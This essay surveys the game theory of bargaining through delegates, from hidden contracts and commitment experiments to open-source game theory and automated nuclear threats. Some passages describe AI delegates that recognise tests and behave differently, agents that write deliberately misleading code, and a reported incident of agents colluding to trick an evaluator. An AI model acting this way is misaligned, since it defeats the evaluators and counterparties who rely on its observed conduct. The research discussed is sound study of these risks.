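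Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the problem depends on ruling out strategies that involve chance. If both sides can randomise and the noise is small, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In this example, the farmer chooses the firm order about 98 per cent of the time. The restaurants always offer 50 after a report of firmness, and they do so about 97 per cent of the time after a report of flexibility. Because she sometimes chooses the flexible order, the restaurants no longer dismiss reports of flexibility entirely, and their occasional hard demands are enough to keep her mostly firm. She earns almost exactly the 49 she would have earned if they could see her order. Even if the report were right only 70 per cent of the time, the corresponding equilibrium would give her 48.

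The equilibrium in which the restaurants ignore the evidence still exists, and they cannot work out from the mathematics alone which equilibrium they are in. But imperfect evidence about a delegate can be worth nearly as much as perfect evidence if both sides expect it to influence decisions, so Bagwell's result does not show that such evidence is worthless.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations where delegation helps even though the other side does not see it. The benefit depends on how likely the delegation is to be observed, whether the parties may meet again, and whether the delegate works under instructions or incentives.

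The probability of being observed can matter a great deal. Suppose the restaurants usually learn nothing about the farmer's order, but with probability m they see it exactly, and a firm order is now free. If they demand 80 whenever they see nothing, a firm order earns her 50m + 15(1 − m) on average and a flexible one earns her 20. The firm order is better when

50m + 15(1 − m) > 20, that is, when m > 1/7.

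The restaurants can do the same calculation, so once m is above one in seven they should expect a firm order even when they see nothing, and they offer 50 every time. An occasional accurate look can therefore work as well as full visibility. It also avoids Bagwell's problem, because the restaurants never have a reason to dismiss what they see.

When the bargaining repeats each season, the restaurants can also learn from a farm's past refusals. An unresolved farm that refuses 20 this season loses 5. If the refusal persuades the restaurants to offer 50 next season, the farm gains 30, so refusing is worthwhile when the chance of persuading them is above one in six. But as more unresolved farms do this, a refusal becomes weaker evidence of resolve.

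The last distinction is between a delegate with instructions and one with incentives. An instructed delegate says what its principal tells it to say, so the restaurants have to work out what she would have wanted to say. A delegate with incentives decides for itself after seeing the offer, and may refuse 20 because its incentives reward refusal. An AI model working from written instructions looks more like an instructed delegate, which makes it harder for its principal to escape Katz's reasoning.

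### When the counterparty assumes the worst

In Li's model, a principal makes a promise and later chooses whether to keep it. Her commitment power is how much she would lose by breaking it, and the other side can't observe this. Li finds that every principal does as badly as if everyone knew she had the least commitment power of any principal.

In the main example, a loan, an issuer offers an interest rate r and an investor decides how much to lend, i. The loan is worth 2i to the issuer, who then owes i + ri. If she refuses to pay, a court takes her endowment, worth θ, and gives it to the investor, so she repays only if the debt is no more than θ. Lending costs the investor i + i²/2, so an investor who is sure of repayment lends i = r. The issuer then earns r − r², which is highest at r = 0.5.

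Suppose a weak issuer has an endowment of 0.1 and a strong one has 0.75. If the investor knew which was which, the strong issuer could borrow at 0.5. The weak one could not credibly promise more than about 0.09, since at that rate her debt equals her endowment.

When endowments are hidden, the strong issuer cannot simply keep offering 0.5, because the weak one would copy her and default. One possibility is that both offer 0.5 and the investor allows for the risk of default. If 80 per cent of issuers are strong, he lends 0.2. The strong issuer repays and the weak one defaults.

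| Situation | Interest rate | Amount lent | Weak issuer earns | Strong issuer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowments known | 0.09 (weak), 0.5 (strong) | 0.09 (weak), 0.5 (strong) | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Hidden, and the weak issuer defaults | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hidden, Li's final result | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The arrangement in the middle row is better than the last one for both issuers and for the investor, but it is unstable. Suppose an issuer unexpectedly offers a rate just under 0.2. If the investor believes she is strong, he lends just under 0.2. A strong issuer would earn about 0.16 instead of 0.1, because she would pay far less interest. A weak issuer would lose slightly, because she never pays the interest anyway and would borrow a little less. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer came from a strong issuer, so strong issuers abandon the arrangement.

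Under this rule, called the Intuitive Criterion, an investor who sees an unexpected offer rules out any type of issuer who would lose by making it, whatever the investor believed about her. Li shows that the rule eliminates every arrangement in which some issuers repay and others default on the same terms, so the only one left is for every issuer to offer the weak issuer's rate. A strong issuer cannot set herself apart with a better offer, because a weak one would now gain by copying it. The proportion of strong issuers doesn't affect what anyone earns, so even when weak issuers are rare, a strong issuer earns a third of what she would if the investor could see her endowment.

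Li's model covers a single deal. In earlier models of repeated relationships, unlike in Li's, private information about commitment does shape the contract. Li suggests that the difference comes from the repetition or from the method of selecting among equilibria in those models.

The theorem is about promises in contracts. Extending it to threats is an inference, and the base game suggests that it would be wrong. A sceptic of opaque delegates might extend it this way to argue that the restaurants should treat a farmer who says she cannot overrule her software as though she could at any moment. But suppose that 40 per cent of unresolved farmers really cannot overrule a firm order, and the rest only claim that they can't. The hard demand would be worth 80 × 0.6, or 48, so the restaurants offer 50 to all of them. The farmers who could have backed down get this offer only because the restaurants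 can't tell them from the others.

The difference is that the issuer has to keep or break her promise whenever the investor lends, while the farmer never has to carry out a threat that works. Weak issuers do default, so strong issuers gain by distinguishing themselves. When the restaurants offer 50, nobody has to back down, so farmers with real commitments gain nothing by distinguishing themselves. Li's result applies more directly when a delegate makes promises, for instance that its principal will pay on delivery and won't overrule the payment.

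### What people do with hidden commitments

These models assume that both sides reason correctly about orders they cannot see. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a simple case without delegates, with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Two players divided 100 points by each making a claim, and if the claims came to more than 100, both got nothing. The second player could look at the first player's claim before making her own, or commit in advance not to look.

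Looking puts the second player in a weak position, because the first can claim most of the points and expect her to settle for the rest. If she visibly commits not to look, the two are in effect claiming at the same time, and half each is the natural choice. But if the first player can't tell whether she has committed, he has no reason to claim less, so she should look. Everybody played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Seventy-two people played with visible commitments and 44 with hidden ones. Another 74 had no choice, and the second player always saw the claim. (The remaining 64 played a version in which the second player chose whether to look after the first had made his claim, with much the same results as hidden commitment.)

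When commitments were visible, at first fewer than 40 per cent of second players refused to look, but by the end more than 85 per cent refused. The average refusal rate was 70.7 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent when commitments were hidden. People learned that a commitment is useful only when others can see it, although they took several rounds to use the visible one.

| Version | Second player's choice | Second player's average points | Both players' total |
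|---|---|---|---|
| Visible commitment | Does not look | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Visible commitment | Looks | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Hidden commitment | Does not look | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Hidden commitment | Looks | 33.7 | 80.3 |
| No choice | Always looks | 34.6 | 83.5 |

The people who committed in secret did worst. They claimed 49 points on average, while first players, who didn't know about the commitment, claimed about 60 on average, so more than half of the points were wasted. These players chose for themselves whether to look, so some of the gap may reflect who they were, but the two sides' claims clearly conflicted.

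*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier version of the study, reports that the two players together earned an average of 74 points with hidden commitments, compared with 83.5 when nobody could commit and 87.4 with visible commitments. If everybody had reasoned as the theory assumes, the hidden option would have made no difference. Secret commitments can therefore make bargaining worse than it would be face to face, but most of the loss here came from mistakes by the minority who made them.

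### Hiring somebody to refuse for you

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested delegation itself, using take-it-or-leave-it offers to divide a sum of money. In some versions the proposer had a delegate, and in others the responder did. Each pair played only once. The principal wrote a contract setting the delegate's pay for each amount he brought back. This pay came from a separate budget, so it cost the principal nothing.

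Poulsen reports that responders whose contracts the proposer could see received 48.8 per cent of the money, compared with 39.2 per cent without a delegate. In theory, they could have got far more by paying their delegates only for bringing back the largest possible share, but none did so. About 12 per cent of the money was lost with or without a delegate, presumably when responders refused offers, so these moderate commitments seem to have shifted money to responders without causing extra breakdowns.

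When the proposer could not see the contract, having a delegate *reduced* the responder's share, although Katz's reasoning predicts no change. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that proposers thought the delegate more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. One likely reason responders lost is that the delegate earned nothing if the talks failed, whatever else was in his contract. Another is that people often refuse an insulting offer out of anger even when it costs them money, and a proposer may not expect a hired delegate to be angry on someone else's behalf.

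If that second explanation is right, the responder's temper had made her refusals believable without her knowing it, and she lost that advantage by sending a delegate who did not seem to have a temper. The same could happen to a principal who sends software, unless the counterparty believes that the software's instructions make up for the missing temper. However, the experiment does not show that delegates made responders harder to read. The proposers thought they knew what the delegate would do, and they offered less because of it.

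Proposers, however, gained from having a delegate, and 75 per cent of them hired one when given the choice. In theory a proposer needs no delegate, since he can already make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. After further experiments, Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the delegate was a kind of hostage. A responder who refused a low offer would punish the proposer but also leave the delegate with nothing, which made refusing less attractive. An AI delegate has no wages to lose, so a principal who uses one may not get this advantage.

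Human delegates have drawbacks too. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) note that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, but that bargaining in real life seems to break down often, which they attribute to people usually bargaining through agents there. If that is right, an AI delegate could be harder to deal with than the farmer herself and still be no worse than the lawyer she would otherwise have sent.

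Delegates may also respond to their contracts in ways that theorists don't expect. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose whether to pay their managers for profit alone or to add a bonus for sales. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, because it should make their manager aggressive and lead the rival to produce less. Owners rarely chose it, and they were right not to, because when the two managers had different contracts they did not behave as the theory predicted. A principal benefits from giving a delegate firm orders only if the other side reacts to them.

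### Who gains by hiding behind a delegate?

A firm principal gains little from secrecy. If her fallback is 45, she will refuse 20 with or without software, and hiding her orders only makes the restaurants more likely to offer 20. A principal with a poor fallback who secretly binds herself to refuse does even worse, like the Copenhagen players who refused to look when nobody knew they had refused.

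Secrecy can help a principal who has a poor fallback and stays flexible. If 40 per cent of farms are resolved, the restaurants offer 50 to every farm they cannot tell apart, including those that would have taken 20. An unresolved farmer therefore gains 30, as long as nobody sees that she told her software to accept 20. Her gain also depends on the resolved farms staying hidden, which they may not do if they can easily prove how firm they are. It disappears if the share of resolved farms falls below 37.5 per cent, and she could have had the same gain by negotiating in person and keeping quiet.

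She might be tempted to pretend that the decision isn't hers. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a three-player ultimatum experiment, proposers could let a third person decide the split, or decide it themselves and claim that the third person had. Responders could not check. A significant number of proposers made the false claim. Koçkesen and Ok's argument assumes that the counterparty at least knows whether it is facing a delegate, but this experiment shows that people will lie about that too. A farmer who says "the system won't let me go lower" may have no such system, or may have set the limit herself.

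## From 2004: Bargaining between programs that can read each other

A secret order has no effect on the other side, but orders written as software need not be secret. A farmer could give the restaurants the full text of the program that will negotiate for her, and they could give her theirs. Each program could then read the other before deciding what to do. Open-source game theory, named after software whose code anyone may inspect, studies such encounters. It offers the strongest version of the view that AI will make intentions legible, because programs that read each other can in theory keep bargains that people who only exchange promises would break.

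### A deal between two texts

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the central idea in 2004, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the farm and the restaurants will deal only once. The farm can send its best vegetables or its worst, and the restaurants can pay in full or invent an excuse to pay less. If both are honest, each gains 2. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 3 and the other side loses 1. Whatever the other side does, each does better by cheating, so both cheat and gain nothing.

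Now suppose each side must submit a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's code before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives Tennenholtz's solution as a single rule: if the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate, and otherwise defect. When both sides submit this program, both deal honestly and gain 2. If the farmer submits anything else, the restaurants' program detects the difference and cheats, so the most she can get is 0. Neither side can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

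The rule is so strict that if the farmer's software supplier had renamed one variable, the two programs would cheat each other even though they behaved identically. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tolerant program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, because there is no valid proof that a cheat will cooperate.

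DupocBot cooperates with its own copy, as long as both can search through long enough proofs. This seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but it follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem says that if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of it existed, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem then implies that the statement can be proved.

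Programs can also simulate each other. In a version by Caspar Oesterheld, the program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated copies cooperates outright. Each copy above it then cooperates in turn, and so do the original programs.

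These programs solve a problem of trust, but they don't determine the price. Suppose everyone knows that the farm's fallback is 15, and take any division of the 100 that gives the farm at least that much. The restaurants' program offers this division to one particular farm program and makes no deal with any other. The farm's program accepts it from one particular restaurant program and rejects all offers from any other. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so a deal that gives the farm 16 is as stable as one that gives it 90. Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if both programs always cheat, neither side gains by replacing its own.

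### Disclosing only to someone who will not misuse it

Tennenholtz's players know each other's payoffs, but the restaurants don't know the farmer's fallback. Reading her program won't necessarily reveal it, because either type of farmer could use a program that refuses anything under 50.

If a farmer can prove her fallback, the restaurants may learn her type even when she discloses nothing. A resolved farmer shows that her fallback is 45 and gets 50. The restaurants infer that a farmer who stays silent is unresolved, and demand 80 from her. Economists call this unraveling, and have known since the early 1980s that it happens under a range of conditions.

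DiGiovanni and Clifton study bargaining in which a side can prove its strength, but doing so is dangerous. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. The first offers a split, and if the second refuses, they fight. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and the country has a vulnerable point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess. If the second country lets inspectors in to verify its army's strength, they will also find the vulnerable point. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, and if the first country thought a strong army unlikely enough, the two go to war.

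The farmer could be in the same position. Suppose the records that prove her fallback is 45 also describe her growing methods, which the restaurants could pass on to a cheaper farm, costing her 10. If she shows the records, she gets 50 but loses 10, leaving her with 40. If she says nothing and refuses the hard demand, she gets 45. So she says nothing, and when 30 per cent of farms are resolved, 30 per cent of talks again fail.

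The solution is for the farmer to use a program that releases her records only if the restaurants' program is bound to offer her 50 and leave her methods alone. Her program can check this by reading the other program's code, so she takes no risk by disclosing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that some set of conditional programs makes an outcome an equilibrium if the players could bring it about together and it gives each player at least a certain minimum payoff. That minimum is what the player could secure if the others shared their information among themselves, hid it from that player, and did their best to hold its payoff down. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning every outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. Without verifiable disclosure, some efficient outcomes are impossible because a player would gain by lying about its type. A program that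 acts only on proven information removes that obstacle.

The theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria, so the players still have to agree on which one to aim for. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on how well rational agents could cooperate, and they say that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency it requires.

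It also assumes that everyone submits a program of this kind, which an unresolved farmer would rather not do if she could hide among resolved ones. In the theorem, the threat of punishment makes her submit one, because the restaurants' program refuses to deal with any farm that doesn't disclose, which would leave her with only her fallback of 15. If the restaurants can't commit to refusing every farm that doesn't disclose, she has good reason to choose an opaque delegate.

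DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a working method that doesn't require identical code. Like Oesterheld's program, theirs simulates the others and sometimes cooperates outright, with probability ε, so that the simulations end. This lets a cheat gain something, but at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. That limit is about 2 per cent of the largest payoff if ε is 1 per cent, and about 23 per cent if ε is 10 per cent. The method also hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real negotiation.

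### Inspecting a copy

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. It focuses on conflict that is bad by the agents' own standards, where another outcome would have been better for all of them. As in Fearon's model, much of this conflict comes from private information and from promises that nobody can trust. AGIs might be far better than people at overcoming both. An AGI could copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy until the counterpart was satisfied that it understood the AGI's commitments.

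The restaurants can question the farmer's lawyer, but they can't repeat the negotiation with him a thousand times to see which offers he refuses. With a copy of the farmer's software, they could try every offer from 1 to 100, as well as flattery, deadlines and a story about a rival farm. If the copy never accepts less than 50, the farmer would gain nothing by bluffing about the software's limit. Her fallback might remain private, but the restaurants would no longer need to know it as long as she couldn't overrule the software.

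Clifton and colleagues don't claim that this would end conflict. Agents may still fail to coordinate on one of several good agreements, and some may want conflict for its own sake. Early in a contest between AI systems, it may also be too risky for either side to adopt tools that make it easier to read.

### Is it the real one?

The restaurants also need to know that the copy they examined is the system they will face. The farmer could give them a copy that refuses 20 and then negotiate with one that accepts it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their own programs have this problem, because a player has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour.

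Suppose both players could replace any program they might submit with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which nobody randomises then produce exactly the outcomes that were possible without code-reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides cheat. The result is a software counterpart to Katz's finding about unseen contracts.

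Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to help, though. Suppose the restaurants use Tennenholtz's program, and they catch a substituted program with probability m before they act. An honest program earns the farmer 2. A disguised cheat earns her 3 if it goes unnoticed and 0 if the restaurants catch it, so cheating pays only when

3(1 − m) > 2, that is, when m < 1/3.

If the restaurants can catch more than one substitution in three, she does better to be honest.

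Testing a copy may be a poor way to catch substitutions. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a counterparty sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can change its behavior on every other input without being noticed. The tests deter cheating only if the program can't tell them from the real negotiation. A capable AI copy might work out that the restaurants were testing it and refuse 20 until the test ended.

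Reading the code directly on the negotiating machine would rule out some of these tricks, but the farmer could keep another copy elsewhere, ready to take over if the first lost the deal. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might bind themselves, adds that a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it. The restaurants might correctly conclude that her software will never accept 20 without knowing that she has arranged to phone them herself if it fails to reach a deal.

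DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a secure box to address a different danger, that the code gives away private information as soon as the other side reads it. Each AI puts a copy of itself in the box, where the copies can read each other in full but can't act on the outside world. They report only what the programs have agreed to do and disclose, and the box erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. The box protects the farmer's secrets, but someone still has to make sure that the AI she uses matches the copy she put in. The practical tools for this are more recent and mostly cover narrower claims than "this is everything my delegate will do."

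The argument for inspected copies depends on the assumption that very capable systems would solve such problems in ways people can't foresee. They may, but they could also find unforeseeable ways to deceive each other, and nobody knows which ability would grow faster.

### Systems that are hard to read even when they are genuine

Open-source game theory began with short programs whose rules a reader could follow. A large language model is a neural network with billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can look up its minimum price in them. *Commitment and credibility* argues that this makes source-code transparency a poor fit for modern AI. It draws a comparison with biology, where scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and their connections but still mostly can't explain how the worm works.

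The essay suggests that people could be better at establishing credibility with one another than AI systems from different developers. Humans share an evolutionary history of living in groups, which helps them judge one another, while two AI systems may have been built in quite different ways. If so, the restaurants might learn more from an hour with the farmer than from complete access to her software. The essay acknowledges that this could change, since advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read if that won them better deals. In that case, there would be an early period when AI systems were highly capable but hard to trust.

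Developers could also make early choices that are difficult to undo. The last essay in the series by Clifton and colleagues, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), argues that even "intent-aligned" AI systems, which try to do what their overseers want, could fight wars that their overseers would not have endorsed if they had thought it through when deploying the systems. For this to happen, the AI must either lack some ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstand what its overseer wants from cooperation, and checking with the overseer must also fail to prevent the conflict.

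This could happen if developers commit to a design that can't make credible promises or prove what it knows. Suppose two governments have each spent years building their defences around a system that outsiders can't read. In a crisis, each system reports that it can't tell whether the other side is bluffing. The overseers can't tell either, and they can't rebuild the systems in a week. The systems' obedience wouldn't help, although obedience is what people usually have in mind when they expect AI delegates to end ambiguity.

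DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly warn that developers who don't coordinate may each build a system with sound commitments that the other's system can't verify. The two systems could then treat each other as untrustworthy even if both are honest and willing to deal.

Clifton and colleagues admit that some of this work may be able to wait until reliable AI assistants can help with it. But waiting avoids lock-in only if the assistants arrive before the design becomes too hard to replace.

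### What carries over from war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to argue that information failures would be especially likely in a conflict between AI and humanity, whereas others expect AI to make information easier to share. He gives three reasons: AI abilities are hard to measure, people can't interpret AI systems, and AIs and humans may analyse the same information very differently. The two sides could also easily disagree about who would win, because they would be fighting an unprecedented war with new weapons.

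Only part of Goldstein's argument applies to delegates, because his AIs fight for their own goals, while a delegate bargains for a person, firm or state. The parties to a vegetable contract don't have to estimate the chance of winning a war. But the difficulty of measuring an AI's ability still matters if the software can improve the farmer's fallback, for instance by finding her another buyer overnight. The restaurants would then have to estimate what her software can do in order to estimate what she will accept.

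The problem of interpretation carries over, but mainly to the delegate's conduct. If the restaurants can't interpret her software, they will be less sure whether it will refuse 20, but not necessarily less sure about her fallback, which they may know from the price of vegetables.

The difference in how AIs and humans analyse information is a real concern when a human buyer faces a machine, but less of one when both sides use the same model. Goldstein recommends designing AI systems that analyse information much as people do, and measuring their abilities more carefully. Both would help in ordinary negotiations too.

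### Language models that write readable programs

A neural network can write a short program to negotiate in its place. The network stays opaque, but the counterparty can read the program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play games this way.

They first tested whether models understand such code. They took 239 strategies that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It scored 88 per cent when the researchers removed comments and replaced the revealing class names, and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was evidently following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies by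 name. Models did worse on strategies that used chance.

An error rate of 12 to 16 per cent doesn't necessarily ruin a commitment if both sides expect the evidence to count, as in the example based on Bagwell's result. Newer models would probably score higher. However, the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to fool a reader, whereas a farmer with a poor fallback might be.

The second experiment did include attempts to fool the opponent reading the code. Two agents, both running on the Kimi K2 model, wrote programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coloured coins, in which taking certain coins raises a player's own score and lowers the other's. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so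 without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped, including by writing misleading code.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. The agents that avoided deception wrote many defensive measures into their programs and were the most likely to copy an opponent's approach.

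This is encouraging evidence that readable code limits what a deceptive delegate can gain. But each pairing had only ten runs, and every agent used the same model, so no deceiver was more capable than its victim. The code also showed only what a program would do in the current stage. An agent could write a different program for the next stage, and its opponent couldn't read the instructions or reasoning behind it. A farmer who shares a program like this makes only that one negotiation readable, because the model that wrote the program is still opaque.

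### When programs can partly read each other

Most counterparties will know something about a delegate without being able to read its code. They might be able to send it test questions, or know which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program it faces, instead of the opponent's code.

They used eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Each program received evidence about its opponent, based on either how similarly the programs behaved or how similar their code was. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this evidence removed, from 0, where a program learned nothing, to 1, where it knew exactly which program it faced. Each program also had a level of caution. At a caution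 of 0.8, it cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew that opponent's identity.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria at each level of transparency, then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With evidence about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 with evidence about behaviour and 0.07 with evidence about the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

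So a delegate may not need to be fully readable to be trusted, but a small loss of transparency near the threshold could end cooperation. The exact thresholds are tentative because they come from eight hand-picked programs, and a few of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, programs still cooperated fully at high transparency, but a single threshold no longer explained why.

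Duclaux and colleagues warn that much work remains before the theory applies to realistic systems, above all in bridging the gap between their "toy programs" and large neural networks. The programs in their experiment also had no private fallbacks. Transparency revealed to each program what kind of opponent it faced, which is evidence about a delegate's conduct. The experiment does not show how much partial transparency would reveal about a principal's resolve.

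More cooperation between programs isn't always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion, in which AI agents that should check one another cover for one another instead. They cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Similarly, two farms whose pricing programs could read each other might keep prices high without any agreement between the owners, and the restaurants would pay more. The restaurants, a regulator and even the farmers might not be able to read those programs.

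### Choosing not to know

Even if both sides could read each other's commitments, they might not want to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) illustrates one reason with a sample program. The program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and is prepared to fight. Anyone whose program visibly gives in to pressure would lose badly against it, so a readable delegate helps its principal only if the commitments it reveals are firm.

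DiGiovanni's model has two stages. Before bargaining begins, each AI can bind itself to rules about how it will bargain. It can also open or close channels for learning what the other has bound itself to, or spend the time thinking and developing better ways to commit. Bargaining starts once each knows the other's final program. If their demands are incompatible, each does whatever it has decided to do if there is no deal.

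An AI might close a channel because a commitment works only on someone who hears about it. Suppose everyone knows that the farm's fallback is 15, and the restaurants can bind themselves to demand 80. If the farmer's software will learn of this commitment in time, its best response is to accept 20, so the restaurants gain by committing. Now suppose the software visibly stops receiving messages until it has bound itself to ask for 50. The restaurants then have no reason to commit to 80, because they would get nothing instead of the 50 they could have had. The people in Copenhagen who visibly refused to look at the other player's claim did well for the same reason.

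DiGiovanni notes that the plan is risky because the other side might do the same. If the restaurants stop listening too, they may bind themselves to 80 while the farm binds itself to 50. When the channels reopen, each side can read the other perfectly, but the farm gets 15 and the restaurants get nothing.

He doesn't assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium, or that they start bargaining with accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. For simplicity, he assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, so the failure in this example involves no bluffing or doubt about the farmer's fallback. It comes from what each side chose not to find out before it committed. Better tools for inspecting a delegate would not prevent it if neither side wanted to use them in time.

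## 2019 to 2026: How people read threats backed by automated systems

Open-source game theory studies programs that can read each other's code. Governments can seldom read each other's military systems, so people have to judge another government's automated threats from announcements and intelligence reports. *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an article in Just Security, warns that states may get worse at sending and reading signals if machines come to handle both the fighting and the battlefield intelligence. Other researchers expect some automated threats to be easier to believe, and experiments since 2023 have begun to show how people react.

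### Weapons that make fighting cheaper

In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) argue that the effect of autonomous weapons on coercive threats depends on the opponent's strength. Once a state has built these weapons, they are cheap to use and put few of its soldiers at risk. A state will fight over something worth v to it if pv − c is above zero, where p is its chance of winning and c is its cost of war.

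Suppose p is 0.9 and the target knows only that v lies between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. If war would cost the challenger 12, it will fight only when v is above 13.3, a one-in-three chance. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 2, it will fight whenever v is above 2.2, a chance of about nine in ten. The challenger can then make a believable threat without an expensive show of force, because the target can see how little the challenger would lose by fighting.

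In this example, the threat also reveals less about how much the challenger values the prize. States willing to fight at a cost of 12 value it at 16.7 on average, while those willing to fight at a cost of 2 value it at 11.1. The target can be surer that the challenger will send the weapons, but has less reason to think the challenger would keep fighting if the cost rose. Sterbenz and Trager expect states with such weapons to start threatening weak opponents over minor issues they would once have left alone.

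Sterbenz and Trager also expect strong states to lose some of their older ways of signalling resolve. Governments sometimes station a small "tripwire" force where an attacker would have to kill it, because the deaths would push the public at home towards war. When machines could do the fighting, risking soldiers this way may seem out of proportion to a minor dispute. Private diplomacy may not help either, since a very strong state risks little by talking tough. They think such states will rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which can itself cause wars because both sides then have a reputation to protect.

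War with an opponent that can destroy cities would do the challenger great harm, however cheap the challenger's own weapons are. Moving drones to the border does not show that a government would accept that harm, so Sterbenz and Trager expect that it would still need to send costly signals of resolve. Risking lives may even become a stronger signal as fewer soldiers have to fight.

Sterbenz and Trager offer a theory but do not test it. The same mechanism could apply in commerce if a farmer's software made it easy to find another buyer. The restaurants would have more reason to believe her refusals because she would lose less by refusing, even if she could still overrule the software.

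### A nuclear threat carried out by a computer

An automated system can also take the decision away from the leader, as the doomsday machine did in *Dr. Strangelove*. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether this makes a nuclear threat more believable. A leader who attacks a nuclear-armed country invites devastating retaliation, so the target has reason to doubt his threat. A computer would launch whenever its programmed conditions were met, unless somebody had programmed it to weigh the consequences.

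Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version of the threat, Putin makes the final decision. In the automated version, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness.

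Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two versions.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public did the same, but Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They reasoned that a real system might well include an override.
- In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions of the 2024 wording, in random order.

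In the 2023 study, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version they read.

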